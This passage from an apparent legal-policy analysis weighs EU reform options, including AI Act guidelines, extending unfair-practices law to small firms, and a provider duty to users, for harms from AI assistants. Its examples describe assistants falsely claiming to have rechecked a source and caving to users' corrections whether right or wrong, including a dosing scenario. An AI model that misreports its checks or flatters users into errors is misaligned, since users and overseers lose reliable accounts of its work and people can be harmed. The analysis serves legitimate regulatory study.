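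A manufacturer with 120 employees will probably not get these terms on its own, though a trade association might negotiate them for its members. Before buying, the manufacturer can still email the vendor to ask how often the assistant accepts right and wrong corrections. A false answer would support a claim for misrepresentation, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

### Options for reform

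The Commission could revise its guidelines on the AI Act's ban without new legislation. It could add an office example and state that an assistant which falsely claims to have rechecked a source is using a deceptive technique, not merely hallucinating. That would help the analyst, the pharmacist and the recruiter. The Commission could also state that a company's loss counts as harm, but the objection to relying on guidelines is strongest here. Guidelines don't bind the courts, and a ban with such large fines needs a clear basis in the Act, so companies' losses are better left to the legislature. A government that wants this change can raise it at the European AI Board, which consists of member states' representatives and can already issue opinions on whether Article 5 needs revision.

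Parliament and the Council could also extend unfair-practices law to small businesses while they negotiate the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The freelance illustrator would gain the most from this change. Under the proposal, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically be unfair, and the Commission could enforce those rules itself in widespread cases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is the real reason for replacing the directive with a regulation.

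The manufacturer would gain much less, even if the law covered firms of its size, because its decision concerned supplier B's parts, not the vendor's product. The DSA Observatory (2026) wants to widen "commercial practices" to include all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online as consumers. That change, combined with protection for small firms, might cover the analyst's conversation. The proposal's treatment of newer AI products is unsettled, since Sibony and colleagues still list AI agents among the subjects that need more thought.

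Small businesses sell as well as buy, so if the new rules protected them, one ten-person firm could use the rules against another over ordinary hard bargaining, and both would need legal advice they can't afford. Limiting the extension to digital services on standard terms would avoid most of these disputes, because customers don't usually negotiate the terms of a €20 subscription. Any size limit would still be arbitrary for the firm just above it.

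The third option is a duty that providers owe to every user, whoever pays for the assistant. This fits the analyst's case best, because it wouldn't matter that she was at work or that the money was her employer's. But a duty to accept corrections would be unsafe. Suppose the pharmacist had misread the protocol and insisted on 300 mg for each dose, while the assistant had correctly calculated 100 mg. The child's safety might then depend on the assistant refusing to give in. Models already have some trouble with this. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, they objected less to false statements when users attributed them to a textbook rather than a friend. A hurried pharmacist may well cite a textbook.

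The duty should therefore concern how the assistant handles a dispute rather than who wins it. When a user disputes a fact that comes from a document, the assistant should reopen the document, quote the relevant line and say whether its answer has changed. It should never claim to have checked something when it has not. If the user is wrong, she will see the line that proves it. The experiments by Jain and colleagues give some reason to expect that quoting sources would help, though less for experienced staff.

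Vendors would object that they can't accept liability to millions of people they have no contract with. Leaving enforcement to public authorities would limit that liability, but the analyst would then depend on regulators with few staff and larger problems. The law could let unions and works councils bring complaints on behalf of employees. It could also require a disciplinary panel to consider the vendor's breach before blaming the analyst for giving in, which would cost the vendor nothing.
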